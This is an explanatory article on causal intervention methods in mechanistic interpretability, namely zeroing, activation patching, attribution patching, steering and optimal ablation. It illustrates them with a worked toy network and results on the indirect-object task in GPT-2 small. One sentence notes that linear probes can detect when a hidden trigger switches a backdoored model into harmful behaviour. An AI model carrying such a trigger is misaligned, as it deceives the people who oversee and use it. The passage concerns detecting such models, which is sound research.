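# Testing what a model feature causes: activation patching, steering vectors and gradient methods compared with zeroing

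## Features, components and the interventions used to test them

In an intervention experiment, a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input, and records what happens to the output. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns language models, which take a text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that might come next. A researcher who suspects that part of a model matters for a behaviour can delete that part's contribution (zeroing, or zero ablation), overwrite it with a value from another text (activation patching), push it in a chosen direction (steering), or use a gradient to estimate what an overwrite would do (attribution patching). These methods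 test different things, and the same part of a model can look essential under one and irrelevant under another.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test animal, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

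$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the final residual stream equals the starting encoding plus the outputs of all the layers. The unembedding matrix then turns that sum into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

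The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel (12 in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers). Heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from their positions, and adds a transformed version to the current position's residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. The function's outputs are the layer's neurons. Here, a component is anything that adds an output to the residual stream, usually one head or one MLP layer.

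The experiments are practical because each component's output is a separate term in the sum. A researcher can drop or swap one term and let the rest of the model run as usual. However, the effects of changing different terms may not add up. Later components take the altered sum as input, so their outputs may change too, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equation omits, depends on the whole vector.

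### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a name having occurred twice. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. They now commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $v$ is that direction (with length 1) and $a$ is an activation, the dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ strengthens it. Barez and colleagues treat this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that finding a direction that changes a behaviour does not show that it is the model's only representation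 of the concept.

Models also seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, in which case the directions must overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation from the list. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard form:

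$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a - b_{\mathrm{dec}})W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = zW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The squared term penalises bad rebuilding and the other term penalises having many active units. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in the model's own activation space.

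A latent is only a candidate feature. Its label usually comes from a person or another language model looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the label can be wrong. The reconstructed activation $\hat a$ also never quite matches $a$, and Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that this error shifts the model's predictions much more than random noise does. Replacing $a$ with an edited reconstruction therefore changes the latent and also introduces this error.

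### Why reading a property is not enough

Before intervening on a model, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it.

Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, imagines an extreme case in which a model's internal vector records only the identity of the current word, with one slot per word of the vocabulary. A flexible enough probe could still tell nouns from other words perfectly by learning a lookup table, even if the model itself made no use of the distinction. Using only simple linear probes weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Accuracy therefore doesn't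 show which of those directions, if any, the later layers use.

The gap also appears in measurements. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased from a model's activations the directions that let a linear probe read a property, then measured the damage to the model's own task. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found that a probe's performance did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ablating SAE latents that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for equally large sets that mattered to the probe alone and 1% for random sets. The probe was therefore of some use for finding candidate latents, but a poor guide to which candidates affected the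 output.

A probe can also read information from a model's activations when steering along the same direction fails to change behavior. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could read from a Gemma model's activations whether a gain or loss was already settled or still on paper, but pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. One failed direction does not prove that the model ignores the information, which may also be represented elsewhere, but the probe's success alone does not show that the model uses it.

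These causal tests matter little to someone who only wants to detect a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect when a hidden trigger had switched a model into harmful behaviour. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, which was enough for detection even if the model did not use the direction they read.

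### The indirect-object task

Many comparisons of methods use the same simple task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model can solve all of them by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. They traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a set of components that carry out a behaviour together. Later researchers can check their methods against this circuit, though Wang and colleagues report that it fails the hardest of their own tests.

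Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

$$M = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

GPT-2 small's logit difference $M$ averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names. A single logit would be a bad measure, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. However, an intervention that lowers both names' logits equally does not change $M$, even if the model has stopped predicting names at all.

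### Four interventions in one notation

Write $M(x)$ for the score of the model's output on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference, and $a(x)$ for the activation under test. Write $M(x;\,a \leftarrow a')$ for the score when the model runs on $x$ with $a$ overwritten by a replacement $a'$ and everything downstream recomputed. The effect of the intervention is

$$\Delta = M(x;\,a \leftarrow a') - M(x).$$

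Some researchers, including Barez and colleagues, subtract in the other order, which gives an important component a positive score of the same size.

**Zeroing** sets $a' = 0$:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = M(x;\,a \leftarrow 0) - M(x).$$

Zeroing an activation tests what the model does without it. This removes everything the activation carries, whether or not it is related to the behaviour. It is also based on the assumption that zero means "no information", which training does not guarantee. The usual alternatives are mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation, which replaces it with its value on a randomly drawn input.

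**Activation patching** takes the replacement from a run on a second prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = M(x;\,a \leftarrow a(x')) - M(x).$$

The second prompt normally differs from the first in only one respect. For the sentence above, it might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the right answer. If copying one head's output from the run on the second prompt sharply reduces the logit difference, the head carries something that differs between the two sentences and matters to the choice. Patching leaves whatever the sentences share unchanged, so it cannot detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the task depends heavily on it. Researchers call the prompt that shows the behaviour clean and the altered one corrupted. They can copy outputs in either direction, and the results may differ.

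**Attribution patching** estimates the same quantity without performing the overwrite:

$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{x}.$$

The gradient gives the rate at which $M$ changes for a very small change in $a$, and the formula assumes this rate stays constant all the way to $a(x')$. If the rate changes along the way, the estimate is inaccurate. The method's advantage is that two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components, whereas ordinary patching needs a new run of the model for each one.

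**Steering** adds a vector $v$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} = M(x;\,a \leftarrow a + \alpha v) - M(x).$$

A common way to compute the steering vector $v$ is to take the mean activation over prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over prompts that do not. Experimenters can also use a probe's weights or an SAE latent's direction. The formula does not keep $a + \alpha v$ near values that the model would produce by itself, and experimenters tend to raise $\alpha$ until they see an effect.

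### What a tester may want to claim

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate four claims that researchers often conflate when they say a feature matters for a behaviour.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value tracks a property of the input | The value separates two kinds of input, including inputs held back from the search |
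| Control | Editing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with the edited value compared with the feature's natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value reproduces the behaviour | Copying the value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched one that does not |
| Use | The model's own behaviour depends on the feature | The opposite copy, or restoring the feature after an earlier edit has disturbed it |

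The natural range is the set of values that a feature takes on ordinary inputs, and it separates control from the two claims below it. For example, Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported a latent in 2025 that is active on names unfamiliar to Gemma 2 2B. Adding the latent's direction at roughly twice the length of the residual stream made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, which is strong control. Che and Li later copied the latent's natural values between matched questions instead, and this transferred only a small fraction of the difference in behaviour.

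They score such copies as fractions. Let $x_1$ be the input that shows the behaviour and $x_0$ its partner that does not. Then

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{M(x_0;\,a \leftarrow a(x_1)) - M(x_0)}{M(x_1) - M(x_0)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{M(x_1) - M(x_1;\,a \leftarrow a(x_0))}{M(x_1) - M(x_0)},$$

with numerator and denominator each averaged over many pairs. A value of 1 means that the copied feature accounts for the whole difference between the two inputs. One might expect the fractions to agree, and they need not. For directions that separate known from unknown entities, Che and Li found strong installation with weak removal in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Gemma 2 2B weak installation with stronger removal.

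With redundancy, installing a component can have a strong effect and removing it a weak one. If two components carry the same information, the model can still use one after the other is removed. A removal that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component, so Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and restoration scores. Many papers call a component "necessary" when removing it breaks the behaviour. Necessity is stricter than use, because a model can use a component on every run and still produce the behaviour without it.

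Zeroing a feature or component tests whether the model uses it for a behaviour, but the result can mislead in two ways. The behaviour may break because zero is an unusual value for later layers to receive, or it may survive because a duplicate takes over. Attribution patching supports the same conclusions as the patch it approximates, but less reliably, because the approximation introduces error.

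### Where the methods come from

Zeroing works like a lesion study in neuroscience, in which researchers damage a brain region and see what the animal can no longer do. By 2019 two groups, led by Paul Michel and Elena Voita, had removed attention heads from transformers this way. According to Ferrando and colleagues, this early work showed that a model could lose a significant fraction of its heads without doing worse at its task. This could mean that most heads do nothing, or that the remaining heads compensate for the ones removed.

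Patching came from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method for separating a drug's direct effect on a patient from its indirect effects, such as headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. They used it to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron or attention head, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that component to the value it takes when the word is "man", which is an activation patch. On one set of test sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Vig and colleagues also noted that a model can be run on the same sentence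 with and without any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions in 2020 and 2021 with a more demanding aim, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following, with named variables such as "the repeated name", and pairs each variable with an activation. The researcher then swaps an activation between two inputs, as in patching, but checks whether the new output matches the algorithm's prediction for the swapped variable, not just whether the output changes.

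Steering has roots in probing. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a trained probe to alter a language model's behaviour. Alexander Turner and colleagues later added difference vectors directly, without a probe. Attribution patching is the most recent of the four methods, and Neel Nanda proposed it in 2023 as a fast substitute for patching in large models.

Because activation patching has several origins, its terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. They contrast patching with ablation at the start of their guide but later count zero and mean ablation as patching techniques. The definition in Barez and colleagues also allows the replacement to be zero or a mean. Here, activation patching refers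 only to copying in a value recorded on another, deliberately matched prompt. Replacing an activation with zero, an average or a random draw counts as ablation.

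## One small network tested by every method

When two methods disagree about a component of a real model, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows in advance what the component does. In a network small enough to work through by hand, readers can find the right answer and check each method against it. The network below was invented for this purpose. Its results are arithmetic, not findings about language models, but later sections show which of its patterns occur in real ones. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommended starting with toy models of this sort, with redundant causes built in, and scaling up the methods that can find those causes.

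The network has seven components, and each letter stands for the activation of one of them. The output $y$ takes the place of the logit difference:

$$y = \min(1, A+B) + C\cdot D + E + \max(0, G-2) - \max(0, 2-H).$$

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | G | H | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

On the clean prompt, the first three terms contribute 1 each, and the last two contribute 0 because G is below 2 and H is above 2. On the corrupted prompt, every term is 0. The difference of 3 therefore comes in equal parts from the pair A and B, the pair C and D, and E. G differs between the prompts, but this does not affect $y$, and H is the same on both.

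### The results

| Component | Zeroing (drop, clean run) | Denoising (gain, corrupted run) | Gradient at the clean point × change | Integrated gradients | Steering by +4 (gain, corrupted run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

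The zeroing column gives the drop in $y$ when one activation is set to 0 in the clean run. The denoising column gives the gain in $y$ from copying a clean value into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. The gradient column is the attribution-patching estimate with the sign reversed, so a predicted drop is positive. Integrated gradients replace the slope at the clean point with the average slope along the straight line from the corrupted activations to the clean ones, with all the activations moving together. Steering adds 4 to one activation in the corrupted run.

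The table has no column for noising, which copies in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run. Six of the seven corrupted values are 0, so for those components noising and zeroing are the same operation. For H, noising replaces 4 with 4 and changes nothing. The two methods match so well only because most of the corrupted values in this example happen to be 0. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures ablations in units of the difference between two classes of prompt, and the position of zero on that scale depends on the data.

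### A and B: either one is enough

If A becomes 0, the first term is still $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and the same holds for B. If both become 0, the term falls to 0 and $y$ drops from 3 to 2. Anyone who zeroes components one at a time will therefore rule out both A and B, although together they supply a third of the output.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends also activating a component on an input where it is inactive, which is what denoising does. With A at 1 and everything else at its corrupted value, the first term rises from 0 to 1, and A gets full credit.

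A search that leaves a component at 0 when zeroing it does no harm works slightly better than one that restores every component after testing it. It zeroes A, sees no drop and leaves A at 0. Then it zeroes B, sees a drop of 1 and keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds this case into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and the activation function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $\min(1, x)$ for these inputs. A search of this kind found one head or the other, depending on the search order, and a gradient method found neither.

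The gradient fails because $y$ is flat around the clean point. A + B is 2 there, and $y$ doesn't change until the sum falls below 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same network to show that deleting an input and taking its gradient can both give 0 for an input that matters. The gradient can also fail on smooth functions, which have no sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x=1$. A gradient taken there would account for about 3% of the rise.

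In this network, taking the gradient at the corrupted point fixes the problem for A and B, whose slopes there are 1, but creates the opposite problem for C and D, whose slopes there are 0.

Replacing features with their means can hide the pair's effect even when both members are replaced at once. Over the two prompts, A and B each have a mean of 0.5. Replacing both with their means gives $\min(1, 0.5+0.5) = 1$, so the output doesn't change, even though the replacement removes all information about which prompt the network received. Neither prompt sets both features to 0.5. Copying both values from one randomly chosen prompt would leave the output unchanged half the time and lower it by 1 the other half.

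Nothing in this network reacts to a deletion, so B has the same value whether or not A is there. Real models can also show self-repair, in which later components change their output after a deletion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that have little effect until the main components are removed.

### C and D: both are necessary

The product $C \cdot D$ is 1 only when both factors are 1. Zeroing either factor lowers the output by 1, and so does zeroing both. One-at-a-time zeroing finds both components here, but adding up their scores would count the same unit of output twice.

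Denoising misses C and D when it restores them one at a time, because their product stays 0 while either one is 0. Restoring both together brings back the missing 1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast with logic gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, which needs both to be on, while denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, which needs only one. Chen and colleagues add a third pattern, simple addition, which both noising and denoising can find. E fits this pattern because it contributes 1 whatever the other components do, so zeroing, denoising and both gradient methods all give it a score of 1.

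Integrated gradients give a nonzero score to every component that contributes. Along the path from corrupted to clean, A + B reaches 1 at the halfway point, where the slope for A falls from 1 to 0, so its average is 0.5. The slope for C equals the current value of D, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5. The column adds up to 3, the full difference between the prompts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proves that the scores must add up to this difference. The four equal scores do not show that deleting A would leave the output unchanged while deleting C would lower it by 1.

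A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual values are correct. The denoising column and the column for the gradient at the clean point also sum to 3, because each credits one pair twice and the other not at all.

The steering result for C and D depends on how the network computes AND. Chen and colleagues use $\mathrm{ReLU}(C + D - 1)$, which equals the product $C \cdot D$ whenever C and D are each 0 or 1. Replacing the product with this version leaves the first four columns of the table unchanged, but adding 4 to C in the corrupted run now gives $4 + 0 - 1 = 3$ instead of 0. Someone who had only the steering result would conclude that C can produce the output without D.

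### Measuring the interaction

The gap between noising and denoising is informative in itself. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the drop from noising equals the gain from denoising plus an interaction term. For a component with activation $a$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the term is

$$I = y(x) - y(x';\,a \leftarrow a(x)) - y(x;\,a \leftarrow a(x')) + y(x').$$

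For A this is $3 - 1 - 3 + 0 = -1$, for C it is $3 - 0 - 2 + 0 = 1$, and for E it is $3 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 0$. A negative value means that the component has less effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state, as with A, because B already does the same work. A positive value means that it has more effect in that state, as with C, which needs D. Patching one component in both directions is therefore enough here to show that it has a partner, but identifying the partner requires patching pairs. Noising A and B together lowers the output by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and noising C and D together lowers it by 1 less.

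Interactions shrink when the two prompts are more alike. Suppose the corrupted prompt lowered A, B, C and D only to 0.9. Noising C would then lower the output by 0.1, denoising it would raise the output by 0.09, and the interaction would be just 0.01. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for smooth functions: the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the function. Even when the two directions closely agree, both can miss components. With A and B at 0.9, their sum is 1.8 and the first term stays at 1, so neither direction would detect A or B.

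Patching and zeroing can appear to conflict, even when the components' effects simply add up, if the experimenter records only which answer wins. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs such a case. In its smallest version, two components add up to a score, and the sign of the score is the decision. Each component is −0.5 on one prompt and 1 on the other, so the score on the first prompt is −1. Patching in one component from the second prompt raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision, while zeroing one component raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged. Khemais attributes the pattern to redundancy, but the effects on the score add up exactly, since zeroing one component adds 0.5 and zeroing both adds 1.

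### H: a constant that looks essential

Zeroing H produces the largest drop in the table, so a ranking by zeroing would put H first. The last term becomes $-\max(0, 2-0) = -2$, and $y$ falls from 3 to 1. But H is 4 on both prompts, so it carries no information about which one the network is processing.

The result does show that the network needs H to stay above 2, but it does not show that H helps produce the difference between the prompts. Deleting H in the corrupted run also lowers $y$, from 0 to −2, so the difference between the prompts is still 3. Patching H in either direction leaves $y$ unchanged, as does replacing H with its mean, 4. The drop comes entirely from the choice of zero, which, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, is an arbitrary value for the model.

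Khemais gives the general rule for an additive model. Patching a component measures how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while zeroing it measures its whole contribution on one input. A component that adds 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one scores 1 under patching and 5 under zeroing. Both scores are correct, but an engineer who wants to shrink a model by removing components needs to know about H, which patching alone would not reveal.

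### G: a route that natural values never open

G ranges from 0 to 1 on the two prompts and affects the output only above 2, so every method that stays within that range measures its effect as 0. Adding 4 to G in the corrupted run raises it to 4 and increases $y$ by 2. Adding 3 increases $y$ by 1, and adding 1 or 2 has no effect. An experimenter who increases the strength until the output changes would correctly find that G controls $y$, but the network doesn't use G to produce its output on either prompt.

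The steering strength explains this, since adding 1 instead of 4 would reproduce the denoising column exactly. It also explains why E scores 4, more than the whole difference between the prompts, although E naturally contributes only 1. Negative steering can also open an unused route. Zeroing H is the same as steering it by −4.

The gradient correctly gives G a score of 0, but its estimate would be wrong if the clean value of G were 2.1. The fourth term would then contribute 0.1 with a slope of 1, so the estimate would be $1 \times 2.1 = 2.1$, which is 21 times too large. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same jump in the estimate with a unit that switches on at 10. Just above that point, the unit's output is barely more than 0, but multiplying the gradient by the input credits the input with slightly more than 10.

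Steering at moderate strength doesn't always prevent the problem that G illustrates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such routes hidden pathways and work through one in a network with four inputs and three hidden units. They subtract the average activation for class B from the average for class A and add the difference, at its ordinary size, to two class-B examples. Both examples flip to class A. One flips through a unit that also responds to natural class-A inputs, but the other flips only through a unit that no natural input activates, because the addition has pushed one of the example's values to −0.5, where natural inputs have only 0 or 1. The output alone doesn't show this difference and is, if anything, misleading, since the example that flips through the hidden pathway gets the higher class-A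 score, 0.5 against 0.25.

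## What to put in place of a removed activation

In the toy network, zeroing H caused the largest drop, while replacing it with its mean changed nothing, even though both removed H. A transformer cannot run with a component missing, because later layers need some value in its place. Removing a component therefore requires choosing a replacement, and that choice can determine the result.

### Six replacement values

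Let $a(x)$ be the activation on prompt $x$, $r$ the value that replaces it, and $D$ the set of prompts that defines the task.

| Replacement | Value of $r$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[a(x')]$ | What depends on how the activation varies across $D$? |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | What does the model do with a value from an unrelated prompt? |
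| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt without the information the task needs | What depends on the difference between the matched prompts? |
| Gaussian noise | $a(x)+\varepsilon$, with random $\varepsilon$ | How well does the model cope with a blurred value? |
| Optimal constant | the constant that changes the output least, on average over $D$ | How well could the model do with any fixed value here? |

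*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$ and keeps the constant $\mu$. In the toy network, H consists entirely of $\mu$, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

The reference set determines what $\mu$ contains. If every prompt is an indirect-object sentence, the mean keeps whatever the component adds to all such sentences, which may include the information that a name should come next. A mean over ordinary web text would keep much less of that information. The set also has to be large. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 prompts. They still had to pool the last positions,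 because only the longest prompts reached them and the average over a single prompt is that prompt's activation.

Counterfactual ablation is the noising patch from the previous sections, averaged over a dataset. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues built the matched prompt $\pi(x)$ by filling the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Researchers have to design a new $\pi$ for every task, and for many behaviours no good matched prompt exists.

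In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how models recall facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The noisy value still depends on the original one, so some information gets through. When Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and optimal constants lowered it to 8.7%.

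### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can harm the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by information in the new value. That information may make later layers compute as if the prompt were different, or it may conflict with the remaining components and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the model relies on the component.

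Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. On $x$ it gives the first label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If an experimenter instead copies in the component's value from $x'$, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the component is equally important in both experiments.

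This example also shows that spoofing and leaving the natural range are separate problems. The value copied from $x'$ is within the natural range, but it does more damage than an unusual value that later layers happen not to use.

### The optimal constant

To measure damage, Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with the original model's. Write $p(x)$ for the original next-token probabilities and $p(x;\,a\leftarrow r)$ for those after the replacement. The loss gap is

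$$\Delta(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x;\,a\leftarrow r)\big),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that makes this gap smallest:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \Delta(c).$$

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better, and the proof is short. Let $R$ be any such replacement, fixed or random. It may be zero, the mean, or an activation from a randomly drawn prompt. Because $R$ is independent of $x$, its expected gap when it takes the value $c$ is just $\Delta(c)$, the gap for that constant. By definition $\Delta(c^*) \le \Delta(c)$ for every $c$. The overall gap for $R$ is an average of such terms, and an average cannot be lower than a bound that holds for every term. Hence

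$$\Delta(c^*) \le \mathbb{E}_R[\Delta(R)].$$

The proof does not cover counterfactual values or added noise, since both depend on the prompt.

Replacing an activation with zero, the mean, a random draw or $c^*$ deletes all the information it carried about the prompt. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond $\Delta(c^*)$ to spoofing. They don't claim that $c^*$ removes all spoofing, because a component may have no neutral value.

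There is no general formula for the optimal constant $c^*$, so experimenters search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses batches of 20 prompts and at most 1,000 steps, checks the loss on held-out prompts every 50 steps, and stops early if it has not improved for 150 steps. However, this recipe minimises the prediction loss on the task rather than the distance from the original model's predictions. The resulting constant can make the altered model better at the task than the original, so the result no longer measures what the component did. The search is unnecessary if the output depends linearly on the activation, the slope is independent of the activation and the loss is squared error, because the mean is then already optimal.

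Li and Janson tested the six replacements below on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, using indirect-object prompts. They used counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison because its matched prompts keep most of the sentence the same.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
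| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing comes from using zero as the replacement value. Zeroing also produces the ranking of components that agrees least with the yardstick's. The rankings from mean and resample ablation agree with it about equally well, although resampling does more damage.

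For the median component, the optimal constant and the counterfactual value give nearly equal gaps, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one. A minority of components must account for most of that difference. Li and Janson would attribute the excess to spoofing, since a counterfactual prompt still supplies wrong names. The toy network suggests another possible explanation. The next table gives the network's squared error in $y$, averaged over its two prompts, for each kind of replacement of one component, with the other prompt as the counterfactual.

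| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C (or D) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| H | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Optimal ablation correctly rates H as unimportant, but it also gives C a score of 0. The best constant for C is 1, which turns the product $C\cdot D$ into D, and D alone distinguishes the prompts just as well. The score correctly answers Li and Janson's question, since the network could have done without C's information, but it is a poor guide to whether the network uses C, which it does on every clean run. A low optimal gap can therefore mean either that the component carries nothing relevant or that a well-chosen constant has let another component do the task alone.

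Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk in using the method to isolate circuits. A fitted constant may bring out a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity.

Their circuit results are still striking. They searched for sets of edges (connections from one component's output to another's input) that could perform the indirect-object task alone. With 1,000 edges kept, replacing the others with optimal constants gave a loss gap 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using random draws. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared much better with the circuits found by search under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower, whereas under the other replacements,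 circuits with fewer edges had gaps 84% to 85% lower.

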